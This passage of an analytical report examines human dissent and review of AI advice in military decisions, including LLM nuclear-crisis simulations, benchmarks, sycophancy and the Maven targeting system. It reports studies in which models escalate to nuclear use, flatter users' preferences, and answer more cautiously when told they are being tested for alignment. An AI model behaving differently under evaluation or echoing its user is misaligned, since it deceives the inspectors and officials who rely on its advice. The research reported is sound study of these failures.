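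Simply requiring a person to approve each recommendation achieves less. Kahn, one of the West Point researchers, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. She puts more faith in testing, clear procedures and rigorous training. She also gives an example in which people do better not to intervene. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick because the computer sets the safest angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

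### When an override pays

Few decision-support systems are as dependable as that flight computer, but an institution can also ask of any of them how often people's corrections would make things worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. Good reviewers reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones and only 10 per cent of the right ones.

The reviewers will reject 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but also 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 40 of their 135 rejections, or about 30 per cent, are justified. The share is this low because there are 19 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, not because the reviewers have become careless. Rejecting even 10 per cent of the right recommendations produces more bad objections than good ones.

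The reviewers prevent 40 errors but also reject 95 good recommendations. Their rejections do more good than harm only if a missed error is more than 95/40, or about 2.4, times as harmful as a wrongly rejected recommendation. The table shows how this threshold changes with the accuracy of the system if the reviewers stay the same.

| System is right | Justified rejections | Unjustified rejections | Share justified | A missed error must cost more than |
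|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 0.5 times as much |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 1.1 times |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 2.4 times |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 12.4 times |

The real threshold for a very accurate system may be even higher, because its reviewers will tend to check it less and so catch fewer of its errors.

In some cases a missed error clearly does more than 2.4 times as much harm. If a system wrongly identifies a family home as a command post, the resulting deaths cannot be undone, whereas a force that wrongly rejects a real command post may get another chance to strike it. But if the system warns of an incoming missile, wrongly rejecting the warning could be the deadlier mistake. A rule that any objection blocks the recommendation would therefore be sensible for the strike but dangerous for the missile warning.

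An institution can do better by reviewing a recommendation whenever someone objects to it. Suppose every objection goes to a second person who has the underlying reports and judges correctly nine times in ten. She will uphold 36 of the 40 good objections and about 10 of the 95 bad ones. The institution then rejects about 46 recommendations, nearly four in five of them correctly.

If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a right decision, the institution is right 950 times in 1,000 with no review. That number falls to 895 if every objection is a veto and rises to about 976 if every objection triggers a check. Lushenko cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and automatic vetoes are one way this could happen.

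This requires 135 checks, which take 45 hours at 20 minutes each, compared with 333 hours to re-examine all 1,000 recommendations. As with the analyst who disagreed with the machine, the gain depends on the second person's errors being independent. The first reviewers also accept ten wrong recommendations, so somebody should check a random sample of the accepted ones.

An objection should therefore trigger a check, not an automatic veto. The harm each mistake could do still matters during the check. It makes sense to delay an irreversible strike until the check is finished, but people should take shelter from a reported missile even if an analyst doubts that it exists.

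### Rank, careers and secrecy

Asch's subjects risked little more than embarrassment, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey. Nobody in these experiments could lose a command or a security clearance, as Colonel Hawkins could have when he defended an estimate of enemy strength that he did not believe. If students will misreport the length of a line when they have nothing to gain, officials with careers at stake may conform more often. But professional duty could also make them conform less. Some of Asch's independent subjects came to think the majority was right but kept giving their own answers because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

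The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of rank. No one in Schulz-Hardt's groups was a general who would later write the other members' evaluations. In the aircraft task, the advice came from an anonymous team member rather than a system the commander had just bought and praised. Kahn and colleagues recognise that standing procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would blame the organisation rather than the operator for the resulting errors, and suggest studying this with experiments on teams.

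The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, so it cannot show what happens to an officer who objects for the tenth time in a year, after her first nine objections proved wrong or her superior began leaving her out of meetings. To learn that, a researcher would have to follow real staff and their promotions for years.

Secrecy may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Members of the groups in the hidden-profile experiments could share everything they knew, and groups with disagreement improved because their members shared it. Intelligence officers are often not allowed to do this. If the railway analyst learned about the field hospitals from an agent whose existence is kept from most of the people in the room, she can tell them that she disagrees but not why. More discussion will not bring out the decisive fact unless someone with authority over the decision is also cleared to read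 the agent's reports.

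## Simulated crises and tests of the AI models

A language model's mistakes about a real crisis are less random than those in the aircraft experiments, where researchers decided at random when the machine's advice would be wrong. The model's answer can depend on how somebody worded the question, what goal they set and which answer they seemed to want, so a dissenter who knows this has a better idea of where to look for mistakes. A second AI can catch some of them, but it will make many of the same ones.

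Commanders have little record of past performance by which to judge a model's advice. Developers have adequately validated few models of tactics or operations other than those based on physics, according to research that Probasco and colleagues cite. Nuclear crises are also rare, so researchers have mostly studied AI advice in simulations.

### Models in charge of countries

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented nations. Another model described what happened after each move. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It adds that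 Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that had no nuclear options. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with changes to the scenario.

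Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios.

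Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 possible actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe by accident.

The table shows how far each model went. Each appears 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

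| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, all but the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear action that an accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

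GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, a ministry that tested such a system only in unhurried exercises might see only its restrained behaviour.

### Did the rules cause the escalation?

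Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning to the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. People who wanted to win under those rules might have escalated too. Since only AI models played, the results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

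*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some evidence that AI players' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference mattered. Other analysts attribute escalation to training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation, and both explanations could be true.

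People also escalate in games. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in geopolitical simulations, and both groups generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. League and Dawson think wargames make human players more inclined to act than they would be in reality.

A dissenter should find out what goal a model's instructions set before arguing with its advice. An instruction to "restore the border" may bias the advice before the model has processed any intelligence, much as the 30-day definition of success did in the hypothetical border crisis.

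### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues used short multiple-choice questions instead of games. Their benchmark is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which also markets a chatbot for government use. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced the benchmark on 3 December. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered each version of each question five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

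In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. But the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. There was no human comparison, so the results don't show which rate is closer to what experts would recommend.

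The results on consistency are more useful to a dissenter. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts. An official who saw only one answer would not know that the next might be different. Running the question again is one of the easiest checks, but it cannot catch a mistake that a model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also the one that most often recommended nuclear use.

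The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. A change caused by language alone is harder to justify. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision and changed only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

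Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change a model's answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, military and civilian victims, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 answers. For half of the answers, the prompt began, "You are tested for alignment with human values." This sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models.

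The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without it, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it, mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. There was no clear general increase in the weight on civilian victims. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell to 0.06, which means it gave nearly the same answer whatever the facts and would be useless for distinguishing a reckless war from a defensible one.

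Chupilkin's result is a serious problem for anyone who certifies these systems. If inspectors make it obvious that they are testing a model's values, they may approve behaviour that officers will not see in use. Inspectors should test the model with and without such cues, and check both how warlike its answers are and which facts change them.

### From a simulated choice to real advice

Officials cannot use any of these studies to estimate how often a real decision-support system will recommend force. Most asked a model to act as a national leader or pick from a fixed list of options. A staff officer is more likely to ask for three draft options, or for a summary of what the adversary might do next. A real system will also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which may change its behaviour.

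A fixed list of options can exclude responses that a model would otherwise propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14 of the latter, the models proposed conditional cooperation. Human reviewers found that most of the alternatives resembled an option already on the list, so the original results are still informative. But a minister choosing from a fixed list could miss the conditions that would make an agreement acceptable.

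The models' sensitivity to wording is more likely to carry over to real use than any particular rate of escalation, because it appeared in several studies with different models and methods. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), for example, simulated a dispute among allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and emphasizing norms greatly reduced escalation. A ministry could measure this sensitivity in its own system by rewording real questions and counting how often the recommendation changes.

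Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues for a stricter rule, under which no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that use. Matlin is concerned that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The rule makes sense for a game whose outcome will support a war plan, but it seems too strict for a planner who only wants a list of possibilities to investigate.

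### When the model agrees with the minister

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured it by comparing how many considerations a model gave for and against the choice a person was already leaning towards. The researchers tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Every model, including the newest, gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but there was no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

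Training models to be warm may be partly responsible. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 Nature paper reporting that such training can make models less accurate and more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a Science paper in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI also promotes dependence.

Sycophancy can make a leader's preference look like independent analysis. Suppose a minister wants to move forces forward, and her aide asks the system to assess "the minister's plan". The system gives five arguments for the plan and two against. The aide attaches this answer to the briefing, where it looks like a second opinion even though the minister's preference helped produce it.

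Suppose a decision-maker's first judgement on yes-or-no questions is right 60 per cent of the time, and an independent adviser's is right 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to about 86 per cent. But if the adviser repeats her view in half of all cases, its agreement raises the chance to only 69 per cent. Its disagreement is as informative as before, but she hears it in only 22 cases out of 100 instead of 44.

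It would help if the person who wrote the question did not know what the minister wanted. Staff could also ask the model the same question twice, implying a different preference each time, to see whether the answer follows the preference. A dissenter needs to see the exact question to do either, so the briefing should include it with the answer.

### When two models make the same mistake

Developers train AI models on similar data with similar methods, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes instead of giving an independent opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

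*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but this comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because nearly every forecaster will miss a truly surprising event.

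Correlated errors can make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, both are wrong about 7.9 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.079). The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which the first model gets 100 wrong. The last row is only illustrative, because the 0.77 comes from probability forecasts, not yes-or-no answers.

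| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First model's errors that the second catches | Disagreements | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 | 144 | 3.3% |
| 0.77 | 79 | 21 | 42 | 8.2% |

Agreement between the two models is strong evidence if their errors are independent, because it cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. If the errors are highly correlated, agreement cuts the rate only to 8.2 per cent, so an official who hears that "both systems agree" has learned very little. Disagreement is still worth investigating, because in every row the first model is wrong in half of the cases where the two disagree.

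Giving a second model different information may help more than buying it from a different company, because two models given the same incomplete order of battle will miss the same things.

### Explanations and stated confidence

A model's explanation can help a dissenter find a false fact or a missing step, but it may not reveal why the model gave its answer. Chupilkin cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' explanations can omit cues that affected their answers. An aide could read a sensible argument for moving forces forward without learning that the words "the minister's plan" had changed the model's recommendation.

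Payne tried to connect reasoning and choice by making models write their assessments before choosing an action. The evidence that this worked is mixed. Claude's stated limit on escalation matched its behaviour. But on one turn it wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then chose a sharp escalation. GPT-5.2 described a plan for multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A dissenter should judge the proposed action, because caveats and reassuring descriptions may have no effect on it.

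Jensen and colleagues asked the models for a short rationale with every answer. On some prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in one run but not in another. An official shown either answer would also have seen a rationale for it.

A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. League and Dawson warn that models invent facts while routinely sounding very confident. A figure such as "90 per cent confident" is meaningful only if people have compared many such figures with what happened, and there have been too few nuclear crises to do that. Some uncertainty also cannot be removed. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a coin toss, where nobody can predict the next result even if they know the exact odds. Great confidence about an adversary's next move is therefore a reason to question what it is based on.

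### A language model as devil's advocate

Researchers have begun adding language models to human groups to argue against the majority. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played devil's advocate in groups with junior and senior members. One junior participant said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Asch's subjects benefited similarly from a human ally. But junior members described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought the AI was not worth the extra mental effort if the outcome would be the same. These interviews are better evidence of how people felt than of whether the groups decided well.

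Later work tries to make the objections more useful. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies two approaches, counterargument and mediation. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups choose among job applicants, and the model must identify the current favourite and argue for a rival in no more than 75 words. It must use facts without inventing any, and it speaks to one participant at a time. This could help with a hidden profile if it prompts someone to mention a fact that only she knows. In an intelligence agency, though, a model that could read every member's secret files would be a security risk.

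American intelligence agencies are interested too. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a government research programme to build software that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions.

The main advantages of an AI critic are that it is cheap, never gets tired and has no career to lose. Unlike Israel's tiny devil's advocate office, software could check every estimate for missing sources, arithmetic errors and undefended assumptions. It could also have questioned MACV's ceiling of 300,000 enemy troops when Colonel Hawkins felt unable to do so openly. But Hawkins's superiors would have controlled its instructions and could have switched it off.

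An AI critic is also easy to ignore. It cannot ask for a meeting, appeal against a decision or testify to Congress, and nobody will be embarrassed about ignoring it. Like a human devil's advocate, it objects because it has been told to, so staff may learn to skip its objections, and leaders could cite them as proof that they had heard the other side.

Software can therefore give a dissenter more skill and time, but it cannot provide a protected channel for dissent or require anyone to respond. It would be most useful as an assistant to an analyst who already has such a channel and a right to a response. She could run the critic on an estimate, check its objections against sources that the first model did not use, and discard the weak ones. She could then submit the rest under her own name, so that someone has to reply.

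## Observation of AI recommendations in military use

Evidence from real military operations is patchier than evidence from experiments, where researchers know which of the AI's recommendations are wrong. Outsiders can check very few of the recommendations made in a war, and the military itself may need months to work out what happened in a single strike. But the evidence from operations comes from people who were under heavy pressure to produce results and whose mistakes could kill.

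Much of what has been observed about AI recommendations in military use concerns the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The project behind it began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

### How Maven carries a target to approval

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software helps analysts identify possible targets. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst can accept or reject the label.

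According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), users can then build a target list by asking for one type of target, such as radar stations, and ranking the results by strategic importance. For a chosen target, the software suggests aircraft or missiles that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The software can then process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

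Palantir later added language models, which answer questions about the data, look for patterns and draft courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the main one for the first months of 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

A person can object at each stage, but she needs different evidence each time.

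| Stage | Possible objection | What the objector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The object in the box is something else | The original image and other sensors |
| Target list | The record is out of date, or the site is civilian | The record's date and recent imagery |
| Choice of weapon | The strike would kill too many people nearby | An estimate of who is there, and legal advice |
| Approval | The strike is unlawful, unnecessary or unwise | Time, authority and a view of the alternatives |
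| After the strike | The target was wrong, or hitting it achieved little | A damage assessment from outside the command |

The commander who approves a strike has the authority to override the recommendation but may know little about the record behind it. An analyst who knows that record well may never learn that the commander has received a recommendation based on it.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army reserve officer who works on military AI, worries most about options that the software never displays. In one training exercise, his team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras for a trainee, who put on a simple disguise, lowered his head and left by a side door. The software gave the camera there a lower priority because it had better matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the trainee had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. This is only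 one anecdote, but it shows why someone checking the software's list also needs the material it left out.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the American military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

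These totals do not show how many targets the software found. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, says officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds in the weeks before the war. It is also unclear how much Maven increased the pace. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from that of having more missiles and aircraft ready.

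Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. The figure of 20 often cited in the press comes from exercises by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 cell of more than 2,000. Tech Brew applied the figure to Iran, apparently without a source for the wartime staffing.

The exercise figure can still illustrate how little time a small cell would have. If 20 people each worked one 12-hour shift a day and did nothing but review targets, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The table shows how the time per target changes with the workload and the number of staff. The last row uses a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which Kane and Chaudhry take from a recent book on Maven.

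| Targets a day | 20 reviewers | 40 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the 38-day average) | 42 minutes | 84 minutes | 421 minutes |
| 1,000 (the first day) | 14.4 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 144 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 28.8 minutes |

The table's figures are in person-minutes, so an analyst, a lawyer and a commander who each examine a target have to share the minutes. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets, each of the three would get less than five minutes per target. However, the table may badly understate the time available for targets on the first day, since officers could have reviewed many of them weeks earlier. The figures are more informative about targets that appeared during the fighting.

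The Army has considered making decisions much faster. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported in 2024 that the ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Many of the decisions would be less serious than a strike on a building, but nobody could re-examine the evidence for a doubtful one in that time.

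### The case for speed

The Pentagon's best argument is that the old process wasted analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. This sounds like a rough guess, but if it is nearly right, an analyst spent only about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift on analysis. Copying coordinates by hand between systems also creates errors that software can prevent.

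Speed can save lives too, because a missile launcher may move or fire before a slow staff can act. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that AI helps his officers decide faster than the enemy can react. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," according to CSET. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference he wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. He said people supply context and legal judgement, and machines supply fast processing.

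Whether this works depends on how commanders use the time they save. If software cuts the work on each target from ten hours to one, a staff can examine the same number of targets much more carefully or ten times as many with the same care. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the military mainly uses these systems to produce as many high-value targets as possible. The figures that officials chose to publicise support him, since they mostly concern volume. Breaking Defense reported that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent in a month during the war, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what users had achieved.

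Feldstein also thinks that leaders mistook a fast pace of strikes for progress towards victory, much as MACV did with the body count. O'Connor writes that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. In November Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Even a reviewer who checked all 13,000 targets perfectly would not have been asked whether hitting them would end the war. An official who doubts that it would needs a way to reach the people who set the campaign's aims, which the targeting software does not provide.

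### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, but a local prosecutor later put the total at 156.

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post (2026) found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A reviewer might therefore have found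 the mistake in a few minutes with an ordinary internet connection.

CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported in March that, according to the military's preliminary findings, Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. CNN later reported that both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for what two sources called "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but that nobody had entered its findings in the database.

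Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, explains why the record stayed out of date. Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for more targets just before the war and in its first weeks. With little time, analysts first updated the records of targets that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority records, some a decade old, were still unchecked when the strikes began.

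Updating the launchers first was sensible. Striking the unchecked sites anyway was the serious mistake, because a building on a naval base is unlikely to move. Waiting would have carried some risk, since Iranian forces could have removed equipment or people from the base. But the checks might not have taken long. If 600 of the first 1,000 targets needed checking, at 20 minutes each, the work would have taken 200 hours, or less than a day for 20 people on 12-hour shifts. At two hours per check, the same team would have needed five days. The real numbers are secret, but even five days seems a short delay for fixed targets in a war whose start date the United States chose.

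### Old data, human review or AI?

The published evidence that old data was the cause is strong. Several news organisations have reported this since March, although their sources may all have relied on the same military inquiry. There is also fairly good evidence of human review. Harici, another outlet that relayed CNN's findings, says a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If so, a senior officer approved a target whose record carried a warning.

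The evidence that AI was to blame is much weaker. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the error, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They attributed the error to "human error in wartime". Klare gives a different account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true if software compiled the list from a database that people had failed to update. Nobody has published evidence that a model misclassified the school as a military building.

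Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and telephoned colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead.

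AI may still have made the Minab strike more likely without choosing the target. If commanders needed Maven to attack 1,000 sites in a day, then without it they might have left a low-priority building until after analysts had updated its record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require the target list and the dates when people approved each entry.

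At Minab, people with authority set aside an automated warning in the databases, which does not fit the usual fear that people will trust a machine that tells them to strike. However, a warning that applied to a large share of the Iranian records would not have shown which one contained a school. Commanders may have grown used to seeing it, or judged that stopping for every old record would delay the war. Automated warnings, like human dissent, need someone with time to investigate them and a duty to explain why the strike should go ahead.

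### The missing findings

The military normally assesses a strike in three phases. The first two establish whether it hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts (usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency) review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military finished the first two phases within a week of the Minab strike but had not ordered the third by early July. Three sources described the omission as unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

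One source linked it to what happened after an earlier dissent. The DIA's unwelcome assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had also been a third-phase review, and Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director. According to this source, senior leaders did not want a repeat. If that is right, the 2025 dispute affected the director's career and also discouraged the military from carrying out another such review.

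A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that an independent officer was already investigating and that his inquiry was meant to replace the usual third phase. He submitted a report to Central Command in April, but the failures went back years and needed more examination. An independent inquiry is a reasonable choice when the DIA's own data may be at fault. But that does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews, when other commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them.

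The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. As of late November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The military has nevertheless changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that officials and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets. These changes address the reported causes well, but Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. New warnings will also help only if commanders cannot bypass them as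 easily as they could the old ones.

### The dispute over Lavender and Gospel

Israel used two AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel mainly proposed buildings, while Lavender helped identify people as suspected members of armed groups. Tech Brew reports that a former head of the Israeli military said one of its systems could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. Like the American totals, this figure measures output and does not show how many targets were correct or how many reviewers rejected.

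The main dispute is over how long people reviewed Lavender's recommendations. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify who was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

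Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably incorrect. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders would accept. Talbert treats the original reports as contested but uses them to illustrate how approval can become a formality. None of these writers has observed the reviews. The officers who spoke to +972 had first-hand knowledge, but they were a small group who chose to talk, and practice may have differed between units and changed during the war. The military has the complete records, but it also has a strong interest in how the public sees them.

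A longer review would not necessarily settle the matter, because commanders also decide how certain they must be before a name goes on the list. Suppose the software gives 1,000 people a 90 per cent chance of being fighters and another 1,000 a 70 per cent chance, and both figures are accurate. A commander who accepts only the first group will have about 100 civilians on his list. If he accepts both, he will have about 400. Reviewers could remove some of them with enough time and independent evidence. But a reviewer who thinks 70 per cent is too low for killing someone has no reason to reject one name in the second group rather than another, so she needs to take her objection to the person who set the threshold.

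### Vincennes and the Patriot crews

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Members of the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles at the airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

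The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. The crew rejected this correct output, but the system had not presented it very clearly. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The captain, who was already in a battle, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

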